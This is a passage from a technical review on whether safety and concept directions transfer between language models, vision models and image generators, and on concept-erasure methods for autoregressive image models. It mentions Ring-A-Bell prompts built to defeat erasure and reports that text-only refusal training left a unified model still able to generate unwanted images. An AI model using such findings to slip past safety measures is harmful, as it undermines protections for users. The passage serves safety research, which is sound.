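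A language model scores each word t by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with a fixed output vector u_t, apart from a scaling factor. The word vector for t at layer ℓ is

v_t = Jᵀu_t.

The product v_t·δ estimates how much adding δ raises the score of t, at that position or later. Among changes of a given size, one in the direction of v_t raises the score most. The word vectors together make up the model's J-space. A word vector, unlike a concept direction, comes from tracing an output back through the layers that produce it.

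Murphy and Brostow computed word vectors for 1,456 English words in 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each of the 207 pairs of models from different families, they compared the cosine similarities among the words. The average agreement between models, measured by debiased CKA, rose from 0.50 in the first block to 0.78 late in the network. When they shuffled the words, it fell to 0.002.

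Some of this agreement comes from the output vectors, which score 0.64 by themselves. When Murphy and Brostow kept the trained output vectors but gave the layers before them random weights, the score was 0.57, so training those layers adds about 0.21. CKA was still 0.72 after the researchers removed what they could predict from how often words occur together, so shared word statistics explain only part of the agreement. However, most of the increase in agreement with model size occurred below about a billion parameters, which fits poorly with the idea that ever larger models keep converging.

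Murphy and Brostow next tested whether vectors from one model work in another. For 56 ordered pairs among 17 of the models, they fitted a rotation (a Procrustes map) on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. They then steered the receiving model with each transferred vector and recorded the side effects on about 2,500 other words. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". In late layers, these side effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map, fitted by ridge regression, reached 0.78, so the rotation recovered 92% of that map's performance, while a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs recovered none.

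Rotations also have a theoretical justification. Current language models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length before a layer processes it. Because of this, a matching change to the weights can compensate for rotating the whole space, but not for stretching it. The angles between word vectors are therefore properties of the model, not of the coordinates used to describe it. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles, but Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis does.

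One of their experiments comes fairly close to safety steering. They computed directions for seven character traits in four instruction-tuned chatbots, using differences between mean hidden states. They then carried the directions from one chatbot to another with a rotation fitted on the hidden states of 6,000 words, leaving out words for the traits. On average, a carried direction had 57% of the effect of the receiving chatbot's own, with an interval from 38% to 78%. A map fitted on single words can therefore carry traits that appear in whole replies, though with a considerable loss.

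### Carrying word vectors into vision models and an image generator

Murphy and Brostow also transferred word vectors from language models to three kinds of model that process or produce images. The table gives their main results, and results for the reverse transfer from image classifiers to language models.

| Model steered | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Model's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
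| Another language model | Correlation of side effects, late layers | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 by definition |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | New object named | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL | New object drawn | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Image classifier trained without text | Rise in relative score, in nats | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
| Language model, with vectors from such a classifier | Rise in relative score, in nats | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

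Qwen3-VL combines a language model with a vision encoder, which turns a photo into one vector per patch. Murphy and Brostow traced the model's answers back to these patches, which gave each word a vector in the same space. They then rotated the difference v_elephant − v_dog from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and added it to the patches of a dog photo, and Qwen3-VL answered that the photo showed an elephant. When they placed two dog photos side by side and changed only one half, the model named the new object for that half in 92% of tests and almost never for the other half.

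The added vectors changed the answers about the object's properties as well as its name. Murphy and Brostow asked questions such as whether the object had wheels or could fly. Where the right answers for the two objects differed, Qwen3-VL gave the new object's answer 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. But the vectors also made it name the new object on 26% of plain grey images, which contained nothing to replace, so they act partly as a bias towards a particular answer. A rotation fitted on GloVe vectors, which come from word co-occurrence alone, worked in 51% of tests. Much of what carries over may therefore be fairly simple knowledge about which words go together.

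A rotation fitted between ordinary hidden states changed the named object in 41% of tests, compared with 80% for one fitted between word vectors on the same 512 words. Most of the gap came from cluttered photos. When the hidden states came from clean pictures of single objects, and a different set of words was used, the figures were 47% for hidden states and 58% for word vectors. Safety directions come from hidden states, so the hidden-state figures are more relevant to them.

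SDXL, the only image generator in the study, drew a fish when given the prompt "a photo of a wardrobe" and a carried vector for fish minus wardrobe. Over 60 pairs of objects, the rotation produced the new object in 55% of images, while the shuffled and random controls did so in at most 0.2%. On 343 further pairs, the rotation produced it in 26% of images and the best linear map in 32%.

This is weaker evidence about image generators than it seems. SDXL's backbone is a U-Net, an older design that relies heavily on convolutions, rather than a diffusion transformer. Murphy and Brostow also added the vectors to the output of SDXL's two CLIP text encoders, before it reached the backbone. The experiment therefore shows a correspondence between a language model's representations and CLIP's representations of text. The backbone generated images from the altered text vectors, much as it would for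 a different prompt.

Qwen3-VL and CLIP both learned from pictures paired with text, which could have created the correspondence. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained only to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered classes. They fitted rotations on fewer than 600 class names and tested them on 120 others. Steering raised the target in both directions for all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model. The average rise in a classifier was 3.1 nats, which multiplies the odds of the target class about twentyfold. This is strong evidence that some shared structure arises without paired data. Video classifiers trained without text gave similar results.

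But the shared structure was coarse. The rotated vector had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The target class beat all of these related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A safe picture and its unsafe counterpart are also closely related, so structure this coarse may not distinguish them.

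The word vectors of vision networks trained without labels or text did not align with those of language models. Murphy and Brostow tested two such families, DINOv2 and DINOv3, by training simple classifiers on top of them. In J-space, the networks had a neighbour score of 0.140 with language models, below the 0.174 they had with random weights. Their ordinary hidden states did align, with a score of 0.215. Murphy and Brostow conclude that J-space alignment seems to require a network trained all the way through to a meaningful output, such as words or classes.

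A diffusion transformer's backbone never predicts words or classes, so it has no output vector for "corpse" to trace back through its layers. An autoregressive image model has an output vector for each visual token, but a visual token usually represents a patch of a picture rather than a nameable thing. A unified model such as Emu3.5 also has output vectors for words, which would make it easier to test. These differences prevent the results from applying directly to most image generators, though they don't rule out shared geometry.

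### Comparing differences instead of positions

A concept direction is a difference between hidden states, so the most relevant measure compares differences. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, did this for 25 vision models and 19 language models. They reduced each model's representations to the 500 directions with the most variance and whitened them, which means rescaling every direction to have equal variance. They then fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 matched items. On other items i and j, with a for one model's aligned vectors and b for the other's, they computed

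cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j).

A score of 1 means that the step from cat to dog, for example, points the same way in both models. Shang and colleagues represented each concept by the average of its examples and found mean scores of 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Networks with random weights scored near zero. Individual pictures and captions scored lower than concepts, with 0.31 between vision and language models.

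In 500 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero, so 0.49 is far above chance. But a vector with a cosine of 0.49 to its target has only about a quarter of its squared length along the target. The rest of the vector could reduce the effect of steering or change something else in the picture.

Shang and colleagues emphasise that positions match much less closely across models than differences between positions do, with a position score of 0.25 between vision and language for concepts. Much of this gap probably arises because they add back each model's own mean before comparing positions, while the mean cancels in a difference. Without the means, the two measures should be about equal, because taking the difference of two independent items doubles both the expected dot product and the expected squared lengths. Bangachev and colleagues also found that subtracting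 the mean and normalising makes models more alike. Whether the means explain the gap matters little in practice for safety directions, because the mean cancels there too.

Whitening keeps a high-variance concept from hiding a low-variance one, as topic hid harm in the four-prompt example. However, Shang and colleagues first discard all but 500 directions, and the discarded ones could contain part of the harm concept. For individual pictures and captions, the score between vision and language was 0.43 with 20 directions and 0.31 with 500, so agreement is highest along the main axes of variation.

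They also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos, and compared it with the original. In the deep layers, the score for differences fell from 1.0 to 0.72, while positions hardly moved. Developers fine-tune chatbots too, partly for safety, so two models whose positions still look alike may now differ in their concept directions.

### From ordinary concepts to harmful ones

In these results, a rotation fitted on some words and objects also works on others. The argument for safety is that it should also work for nudity and violence, because people describe them in the same language and photograph them with the same cameras as dogs and wardrobes. If one rotation R relates two models on all inputs, it maps every concept direction from one model to the other, including those for concepts not used to fit R. A developer could then compute a safety direction in a language model,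 where labelled examples are plentiful, and transfer it to an image generator with a rotation fitted only on harmless anchors.

The claim may not hold for "all inputs", because anchors determine R only along the directions in which they vary. Murphy and Brostow limit their claims to that part of the space. If gore changes hidden states in a way that dogs and wardrobes never do, the fit does not determine where R sends that change. Thousands of varied anchors make a complete gap less likely, but R can still fit poorly along directions in which they vary little. Shang and colleagues also split their concepts at random, so a test concept could have close relatives among the anchors, whereas a harm direction transferred with harmless anchors would have none. The failure of vec2vec on medical records shows how much accuracy can fall in such a transfer.

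Filtering an image generator's training data or training a chatbot to refuse could also change how that model represents harm without changing how it represents wardrobes. A rotation fitted on wardrobes would not correct for that change.

These experiments make it reasonable to expect that a safety direction transferred from one model to another will point roughly the right way, especially between two language models. Between language and vision models, transferred vectors often fell far short of the model's own, even for ordinary objects. None of the experiments measured a direction for nudity, violence or hate, and none examined the backbone of a diffusion transformer or an autoregressive image model.

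## The case that models share only coarse structure

The evidence for convergence may show only that networks form similar broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. A language model and a vision model might both separate streets from kitchens, yet two streets that are close together in one model could be far apart in the other. Whether a safety direction transfers between models would then depend on how fine a distinction it captures.

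### Agreement after correcting for chance

Gröger and colleagues reran the original test of convergence on 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They calibrated each similarity score against shuffled pairings of pictures and captions to remove the chance similarity that grows with a model's width and depth. The table gives the correlation between similarity and the language models' skill at predicting text. A high correlation means that better language models tend to be more similar to vision models.

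| Measure | Correlation with skill, raw | Correlation with skill, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in global measures largely disappears, although 0.45 is still a moderate correlation. The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changes. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so language and vision models share some global structure, but there is little sign that they share more of it as language models improve.

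Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. Sharing neighbours is weaker than sharing geometry, because two networks can have identical neighbour lists but different distances. This matters for safety because a rotation can map directions accurately from one space to another only if their distances roughly match. In the four-prompt example, the neighbour lists matched perfectly even though one model didn't represent harm at all.

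The evidence on distances is less convincing than that on neighbours. It comes from a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs, and for most pairs this score did not exceed chance after calibration. But the raw scores were all near 1, probably because the setting was so narrow that each input counted as similar only to itself. At such a setting, the measure can't detect agreement on distances even where it exists. At broader settings, significant similarity remained.

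### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues object that the surviving agreement isn't local. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 inputs, so comparing them tests agreement only on broad categories. To test finer agreement between the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, they kept the 1,024 pictures as queries and added up to 15 million other captioned pictures as possible neighbours.

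The neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. A score of 0.008 at k = 10 means that the two models share one neighbour for roughly every 12 queries. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicate pictures that their filter had missed.

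The measure doesn't by itself cause such a collapse. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA shared the same single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries at every collection size, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45%. Scores between models of the same modality at most halved, while the score between pictures and text at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. That score still fell with larger models, other model families and a new search for the best layers. It also fell when descriptions of nearly 500 words each replaced the Wikipedia captions of a million pictures.

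The score did stay stable when k grew in proportion to the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. Similarly, among a million pictures, the link between the score and language models' skill vanished at k = 10 but reappeared at k = 10,000, which is 1% of the collection. Gröger and colleagues varied k from 10 to 100, or 1% to 10% of their collection, so all their neighbour scores fall in the coarse range. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the local agreement, which survived calibration, and the global agreement, which did not, both reflect the same coarse overlap.

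The objection about scale is sound, but the difference between ranks and distances remains. Agreement on the nearest 10,000 of a million pictures is still agreement about order, and it survived calibration, unlike the trend in CKA. The finest test is also stricter than most safety tools need. A probe for violence has to separate violent scenes from harmless ones, which doesn't require identifying the ten most similar scenes among 15 million.

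### What the shared part consists of

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes, to find out what the models have in common. They gave the photographs to DINOv2 and 500-word descriptions of them to 12 language models. Their ceiling was the agreement between vision models that process the same photographs.

Agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of this ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. CKA mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, whereas RSA also depends on small differences in distance. To locate the agreement, the researchers reduced both representations to their leading principal components, then gradually added the others back. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by only 0.01 because those three components accounted for 80% of its weight.

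The later components carry fine structure rather than noise, and that structure is consistent within each modality but differs between the two. As the researchers added these components, each reduced representation matched its own full version more closely. Two vision models also agreed on them, with RSA between the models falling by at most 0.02 from its peak to the full representation. The peak at three components recurred in almost every comparison across the 12 language models.

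On the Wikipedia pictures, longer captions raised RSA between vision and language models from 0.48 to 0.64, but the gains stopped at around 250 words. RSA between language models given the same captions stayed at 0.92 or above throughout. The original Wikipedia captions produced lower RSA than even the shortest new ones, so the text Gröger and colleagues used limited how much agreement they could find.

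One result fits the coarse-only account less well. Koepke and colleagues also computed RSA separately within each ImageNet class, so that images of one dog breed, for example, were compared only with each other. Vision and language reached 77–85% of the ceiling, a larger share than across the whole collection. If the disagreement lay mainly within categories, the share should have been smaller. Vision models may agree less with one another within a class, which would lower the ceiling and so raise the share. Classes also contain broad divisions, such as dogs indoors and dogs on a beach, which long captions describe. A distinction may therefore count as coarse because it accounts for much of the variation among the inputs being compared, whether or not it separates categories.

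### Cleaner captions and newer models

Koepke and colleagues also questioned whether agreement keeps growing. They fitted the original trend to 19 older language models and applied it to 36 recent ones. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the fitted line predicted the recent models' neighbour scores less accurately than the average of those scores did. On two tests closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued.

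Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that this was due to the captions. They compared 21 language models with the vision network DINOv3 on several collections of captioned pictures. On the Wikipedia pictures, the neighbour score correlated at 0.46 with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with careful human descriptions, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The quality of a caption therefore seems to matter more than its length. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had no significant correlation with the score. This makes sense if pictures and text share knowledge about the world, since arithmetic depends little on it.

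The reply restores the trend, but the gap between modalities remains. On the Wikipedia pictures, the best score between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, against 0.538 for two vision models and about 0.5 for two language models. With cleaner captions, the score between pictures and text exceeded 0.3. Herbst and colleagues also used k = 10 among 1,024 pictures for nearly all their tests, so they didn't address the collapse in larger collections.

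In the same study, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, scored 0.317 on the COCO photographs, no better than the best pairs of separately trained models. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a newer model also trained for matching, reached 0.407. Image generators also learn from captioned pictures, and the CLIP result suggests that paired training alone doesn't ensure closer agreement.

The other finding is that about 100 principal components were enough to preserve most of the neighbour score, while very strong compression destroyed it. This is consistent with the three components that Koepke and colleagues found, because the two measures differ. Three directions are enough to put all the distances in roughly the right order, but finding an input's nearest neighbours takes many more. A harm direction could therefore lie outside the top three and still be part of what vision and language share.

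### The similarity of untrained networks

High similarity between two language models can come from their shared architecture rather than from what they learned about the world. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random weights. The untrained networks had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 with one another, compared with only 0.612 for the trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer architecture, and that training drives models apart as each develops its own way of computing.

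The drop in CKA with training, from 0.864 to 0.612, is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it may be a drop in chance similarity. With 800 inputs and hidden states of 4,096 entries, independent noise would score about 0.84, and this chance score is usually lower for trained networks. The neighbour score is better evidence, because chance would give less than 0.01 here. It also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435.

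A plausible reason is that untrained transformers preserve overlap in wording. Each one gives every token a random vector and mixes the vectors of the whole prompt, so any untrained transformer will place two problems with many words in common close together. Shuffling the inputs can't correct for this, because the similarity is real even though it has nothing to do with what the networks learned.

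The same effect could mislead a study of harm. Requests for help making a bomb share words, so even random networks might group them. Researchers who find that two chatbots arrange harmful prompts alike should check that the similarity is weaker in untrained copies. However, Usama and Chang's result doesn't mean that all similarity comes from architecture. When Shang and colleagues compared differences between concepts, networks with random weights scored near zero and trained ones scored far higher. Wording also can't explain agreement between a language model and a vision model, because the vision model never processes the words.

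Usama and Chang found that agreement between language models also varies by layer. They split each trained model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Language models thus seem to process questions similarly but prepare their answers differently. If this holds for harmful requests, a shared harm direction should be easier to find in the middle layers than in the layers that prepare a refusal.

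### Why coarse structure might be shared

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the pattern. The researchers assume that text and images have a hidden hierarchy whose upper levels hold abstract content and whose lower levels are specific to a language or modality. To study this, they generated artificial languages in which one abstract symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, producing a sentence of 16 tokens. Two languages can have the same rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower levels.

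The best way to predict the next token in such a language is to infer the abstract symbols from the tokens so far, then work back down to the next token. A network that does this step by step has language-specific content in its early and late layers and shared content in the middle. Transformers trained on these languages followed this pattern. The hidden states of a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, and the similarity was greater when the languages had more levels in common. The same held for two networks trained separately, one on each language. OLMo-3-7B, a real language model, showed the same pattern across its layers for English and Polish.

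Doshi and colleagues distinguish this similarity from alignment, in which one network represents the content shared by two languages along the same directions. A probe built in one language works unchanged in the other only if the two are aligned. In their experiments, alignment arose when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed both languages. The closest counterpart among image generators would be a unified model trained on sequences that mix text and images, though the experiments involved only artificial languages and text.

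If pictures and captions contain different information, larger models won't remove the difference. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) gives two examples from COCO. A photograph of a street with red buses and one of an old building at night had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in a vision model, but their captions scored only 0.44 in a text model. Two photographs of small birds on branches scored −0.06, although their captions scored 0.97. For about 2% of pairs, the two similarities differed by more than 0.4.

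They argue from such cases that no linear map can align vision with language, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Their theorems concern exact maps, and steering can work with an approximate one. They also report that the mismatch in cosine similarities is about three times as large between modalities as within one, but their within-modality baselines compare closely related models. When they compared DINOv3 with CLIP's image encoder, the mismatch was about three times larger still, although both networks process images.

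They also found that a model that joins a vision network to a language model can fail to recognise a concept that both parts represent, if the concept is missing from the paired data used to connect them. This result is more worrying for safety, because a map fitted only on harmless anchors leaves out harmful concepts in the same way.

### Broad and fine distinctions among harms

None of these studies tested harmful content, so applying them to harm means reasoning by analogy from birds, buses and dogs. By that analogy, the distinction between violent and peaceful scenes may be coarse enough for models to share. Blood, weapons and injured bodies change much of a picture and much of its caption, so violent scenes should lie near one another in both vision models and language models. A direction from violent scenes to peaceful ones in one model would then have a rough counterpart in the other.

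The distinction between a medical nude and a sexual one may be too fine for image and language models to share. A photograph for a dermatology textbook and an erotic photograph can show the same body in a similar pose, so a vision model might place them close together. Their captions would have almost no words in common. The red buses and the old building are another case of similar pictures with dissimilar text. A language model could easily separate the two kinds of nude along a direction that has no close match in an image backbone.

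A safety direction carried over from the language model might then have little effect, or it might follow the broad distinction that both models have and remove all nudity, including the textbook photograph. Agreement scores wouldn't show which distinction the models share. Landau and Keren (2026) argue more generally in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similar structure in two networks does not establish what either one represents. Two models could both separate nudes from other pictures because of the bare skin, without either representing sexual content.

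A concept with a broad meaning is also not necessarily coarse in the sense that these studies measured. Vision and language mostly share the variation that dominates a collection. Violence is a broad category, but it is rare in ordinary captions, so its direction may account for very little variance. The shared part of about 100 dimensions has more room for a harm direction than the top three components do, but none of these studies checked whether it contains one.

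However, a safety direction is an average over many pairs of inputs, and averages agree better across models than single inputs do. When Koepke and colleagues replaced each ImageNet class with its average, adding the later components reduced RSA by only 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.10 to 0.25 for individual pictures. Averaging evidently cancels much of the fine disagreement. A direction computed from thousands of matched prompts could therefore carry over between models better than the scores for individual inputs suggest, provided that the models don't differ about harm in the same way on every pair.

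The coarse-only view gives much less reason to doubt transfer between language models, since they agree on fine structure as well as broad categories when they process the same text. An image generator's text encoder is often a language model, so even the distinction between medical and sexual nudes might carry over to it. The doubt applies mainly to transfer to the generator's backbone.

One could test this by steering a generator with a direction transferred from another model and giving it prompts for medical illustrations and classical paintings as well as sexual images. The usual measures would not detect the problem, because NudeNet flags nudity whatever its purpose. A direction that erased every nude would therefore get an excellent (low) attack success rate.

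## The case that harmful concepts are held separately by architecture and modality

A more pessimistic view is that each kind of generator represents harm in its own way, so even a broad distinction like violent versus peaceful has no usable counterpart in another kind. Most of the evidence comes from concept erasure. Researchers developed many erasure methods for diffusion models, but on autoregressive image models these methods often failed to remove the concept or badly damaged the images. If both kinds of model represented nudity in the same way, one might expect the same edit to remove it from both.

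### Why diffusion erasure breaks down

ESD, a standard erasure method for diffusion models, trains a copy of the model to predict the following noise for a prompt c that contains the concept:

ε_target = ε(x | ∅) − η·[ε(x | c) − ε(x | ∅)].

Here x is a partly noisy image, ε(x | c) is the noise that the original model predicts for the prompt c, ∅ is an empty prompt, and η sets the strength. The bracketed term is what the prompt adds to the prediction, so subtracting it pushes the model away from the concept. Both predictions use the same noisy image, and researchers can train on one randomly chosen denoising step at a time.

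An autoregressive model has no denoising steps and so no noise prediction, ε. The nearest equivalent is z, the scores it gives every visual token before choosing the next one. In *Obliviate*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) explain why replacing ε with z is not enough. The scores for each token depend on all the tokens before it. If the model generates one image from the harmful prompt and another from the empty prompt, the two partial images soon differ, so the difference in scores no longer isolates the concept. When they used this approach to erase the Coca-Cola logo from Liquid, a unified autoregressive model, the images lost coherence before the logo disappeared.

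Other diffusion methods also cause problems. One trains the model to respond to the harmful prompt with random noise, which is a sensible prediction for a diffusion model. When Zhong and colleagues tried this on Infinity-2B, which generates images scale by scale, the model lost the ability to generate images from text.

Discrete tokens also cause a problem because many different tokens can produce nearly the same patch of a picture. A model trained to avoid one token for the curve of a logo can still use another that looks similar. A scale-by-scale model also spreads a concept over several scales. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, measured this through cross-attention, which brings information from the prompt into the image tokens in these models. For each layer, scale and position in the image, they computed how much information came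 from the words for the concept and averaged the result over many prompts. Concepts first appeared at certain coarse scales and at relatively few positions.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether these positions matter by replacing the prompt with a neutral one at the top 5% of them. In Infinity-8B, this cut the number of nude body parts detected over 4,703 prompts from 211 to 55, but FID worsened from 29 to 52. A diffusion transformer generates the whole picture at one resolution, so it has no direct counterpart to this map of scales.

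Another obstacle is that many diffusion methods edit cross-attention layers, which token-by-token models such as LlamaGen lack (Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025, *VCE*).

### Erasure built for autoregressive models

VCE, the method that Han and colleagues developed for LlamaGen, teaches the model with pairs of pictures:

1. LlamaGen generates pictures from prompts that contain the unsafe concept.
2. A language model that can process images describes each picture and removes the unsafe elements from its description.
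3. LlamaGen generates a second picture from the cleaned description.
4. Training makes the safe picture more probable and the unsafe one less so.

The last step adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. With y⁺ for the safe picture, y⁻ for the unsafe one, p for the model in training and p₀ for the original, the loss is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|)·log[p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)] − (β/|y⁻|)·log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] ),

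where σ is the logistic function, |y| is the number of tokens in a picture and β sets the strength. Without the division by |y|, training collapsed. Han and colleagues also drop random words from the prompts, so that the model has to learn from the visual contrast. VCE never locates nudity inside the network. The difference between the paired pictures defines the concept.

Zhong and colleagues' method, S-VARE, depends on an unusual feature of Infinity, which represents each visual token as a string of bits. During training, S-VARE compares the bits the model predicts for a harmful prompt with those the original model produces for a neutral one. It corrects a token only if at least a quarter of its bits differ, because Infinity was already trained to tolerate small errors. A second loss keeps the model's output for neutral prompts unchanged. S-VARE edits the cross-attention layers and the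 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

Obliviate, the method of Shakibania and colleagues, first has the original model generate a complete harmful image. It then runs the model over that image's tokens twice, once with the harmful prompt and once with an empty one. The partial picture is now identical in both runs, so the difference in scores shows what the prompt contributes at each token. The training target is

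z_target = z(∅) − η·[z(c) − z(∅)].

The target stays close to the original scores where the prompt makes little difference, as it might in a patch of background. Obliviate trains on all the image's tokens at once. It also matches the whole probability distribution over tokens instead of a single best token, which helps suppress several similar-looking tokens together.

The table compares methods built for autoregressive models with ones adapted from diffusion models. The percentages are for Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts designed to defeat concept erasure.

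| Model | Measure of nudity | Before erasure | Adapted diffusion methods | Built for autoregressive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | Body parts detected | 269 | 47–233 | 46 |
| Infinity-2B | Sensitive body parts detected | 158 | 20–122 | 5 |
| Infinity-8B | Body parts detected | 211 | 103–144 | 25–163 |
| Liquid | Images flagged | 92% | 59% | 3% |
| Emu3-Gen | Images flagged | 82% | 48% | 12% |
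| Janus-Pro | Images flagged | 56% | 22% | 1–12% |

The purpose-built methods usually outperform the adapted ones, and the counts understate their advantage. On LlamaGen, the best adapted method, CRE, nearly matched VCE in total but left 34 exposed female breasts, compared with 5 for VCE. On Infinity-2B, most of the adapted methods removed nudity largely by damaging the model's ability to draw people. Detections of harmless body parts such as feet fell from 112 to between 2 and 34 for every adapted method except UCE, which barely erased anything, compared with 57 for S-VARE. The adapted methods also could be trained on Infinity-2B only within Zhong and colleagues' framework, which feeds the network tokens from the neutral prompt.

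Infinity-8B is an exception to this pattern, where MACE, a diffusion method, left 103 detections, while EAR, a method for autoregressive models, left 163 and worsened FID from 29 to 95. MACE also left fewer detections than EAR on HunyuanImage-3.0 (198 versus 239). EAR's developers designed it for models that generate token by token, but Jiang and colleagues treat Infinity-8B and HunyuanImage-3.0 as scale-by-scale models. A mismatch between two autoregressive designs can therefore weaken a method more than a mismatch between diffusion and autoregression. Each team also adapted the methods it was trying to beat itself, so those adaptations may be weaker than they could be.

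The effect of erasure also varied by type of harm. Obliviate reduced the share of images flagged as gory from 88% to 39% in Liquid, from 87% to 57% in Emu3-Gen and from 95% to 78% in Janus-Pro, much less than it reduced nudity. But when Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Infinity-8B at the positions they had located, detections of violence fell by 76% and those of nudity by 64%, so Obliviate's weaker effect on gore may not mean that these models spread gore more widely through the network. The detector may explain part of Obliviate's result, since Q16 flags many kinds of disturbing content and can still flag an image after the blood has been removed.

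The wording of the concept also affected how well Obliviate erased it. For nudity, a long description of related content worked better than a short phrase. In Emu3-Gen, 5% of images were flagged with the description and 28% with the phrase. For the Coca-Cola logo, the brand name worked better, leaving 4% of images flagged, compared with 91% for a detailed description of the lettering. Nudity seems to cover a broad region of meanings and the logo a narrow one, which suggests that a single direction may capture some concepts much better than others.

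### Drawing and describing in one model

Unified models let researchers compare modalities within a single network. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory, first as pictures and then, in separate conversations, as written descriptions. They checked each result against a list of the poster's contents. The descriptions failed 45% of the items, compared with about 6% for the pictures. Many descriptions included invented characters or objects, while the pictures contained only minor mistakes. The researchers call this gap modal aphasia, after the loss of language that can follow brain damage.

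They reproduced it under controlled conditions in Janus-Pro and Harmon, two open models that generate images in different ways. They trained each model to draw 600 synthetic faces from made-up names, updating only the part of the network that came from a language model, so anything the models learned about the faces had to be stored there. Both models drew the faces accurately. But when the researchers gave them a name and asked multiple-choice questions about features such as eye colour or hairstyle, they answered barely better than guessing.

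Memorising whole pictures can't fully explain this. In another experiment, the researchers taught the models made-up words for shapes, positions, colours and patterns, and the models could then draw combinations they hadn't seen in training. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but scored below the 25% expected from guessing when asked what the position words meant.

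Aerni and colleagues also tested what this means for safety, using a harmless kind of image as a stand-in for unsafe content. They trained Janus-Pro on text alone to decline requests for such images. Afterwards, it declined most plainly worded requests, but some requests still produced the images, and it could draw them as well as before. A developer who checks only a unified model's text could therefore miss that the model can still generate unsafe images.

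All of this evidence comes from the models' outputs. Aerni and colleagues did not compare hidden states, so their results don't establish that the model has one representation of a concept for pictures and another for text. They liken modal aphasia to the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that B is A. That failure happens within text alone, so it doesn't require separate representations for separate modalities. Similarly, training a model to go from a name to a face may not teach it to go from the name to the words "brown eyes". The hidden state for the name could contain the eye colour in a form that affects the picture but not the answer, which a probe could test.

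The safety result has an even simpler explanation. The training taught Janus-Pro to refuse requests for harmful concepts, and there is little reason to expect this to remove the concepts themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that language models represent harm and refusal separately even when they process only text.

Unified models can also be less safe with images than with text, as GPT-5 was in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, UniSAFE. This gap is uneven across the open models.

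| Model | Harmful output, text to image | Harmful output, text to text |
|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Show-o2 | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 50.3% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% |

Show-o2's text output is much less safe than that of its predecessor, Show-o, while its image output is about as safe. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the underlying language model changed from Phi-1.5 to Qwen2.5. If so, a safety gap between modalities can depend on which language model a developer started from.

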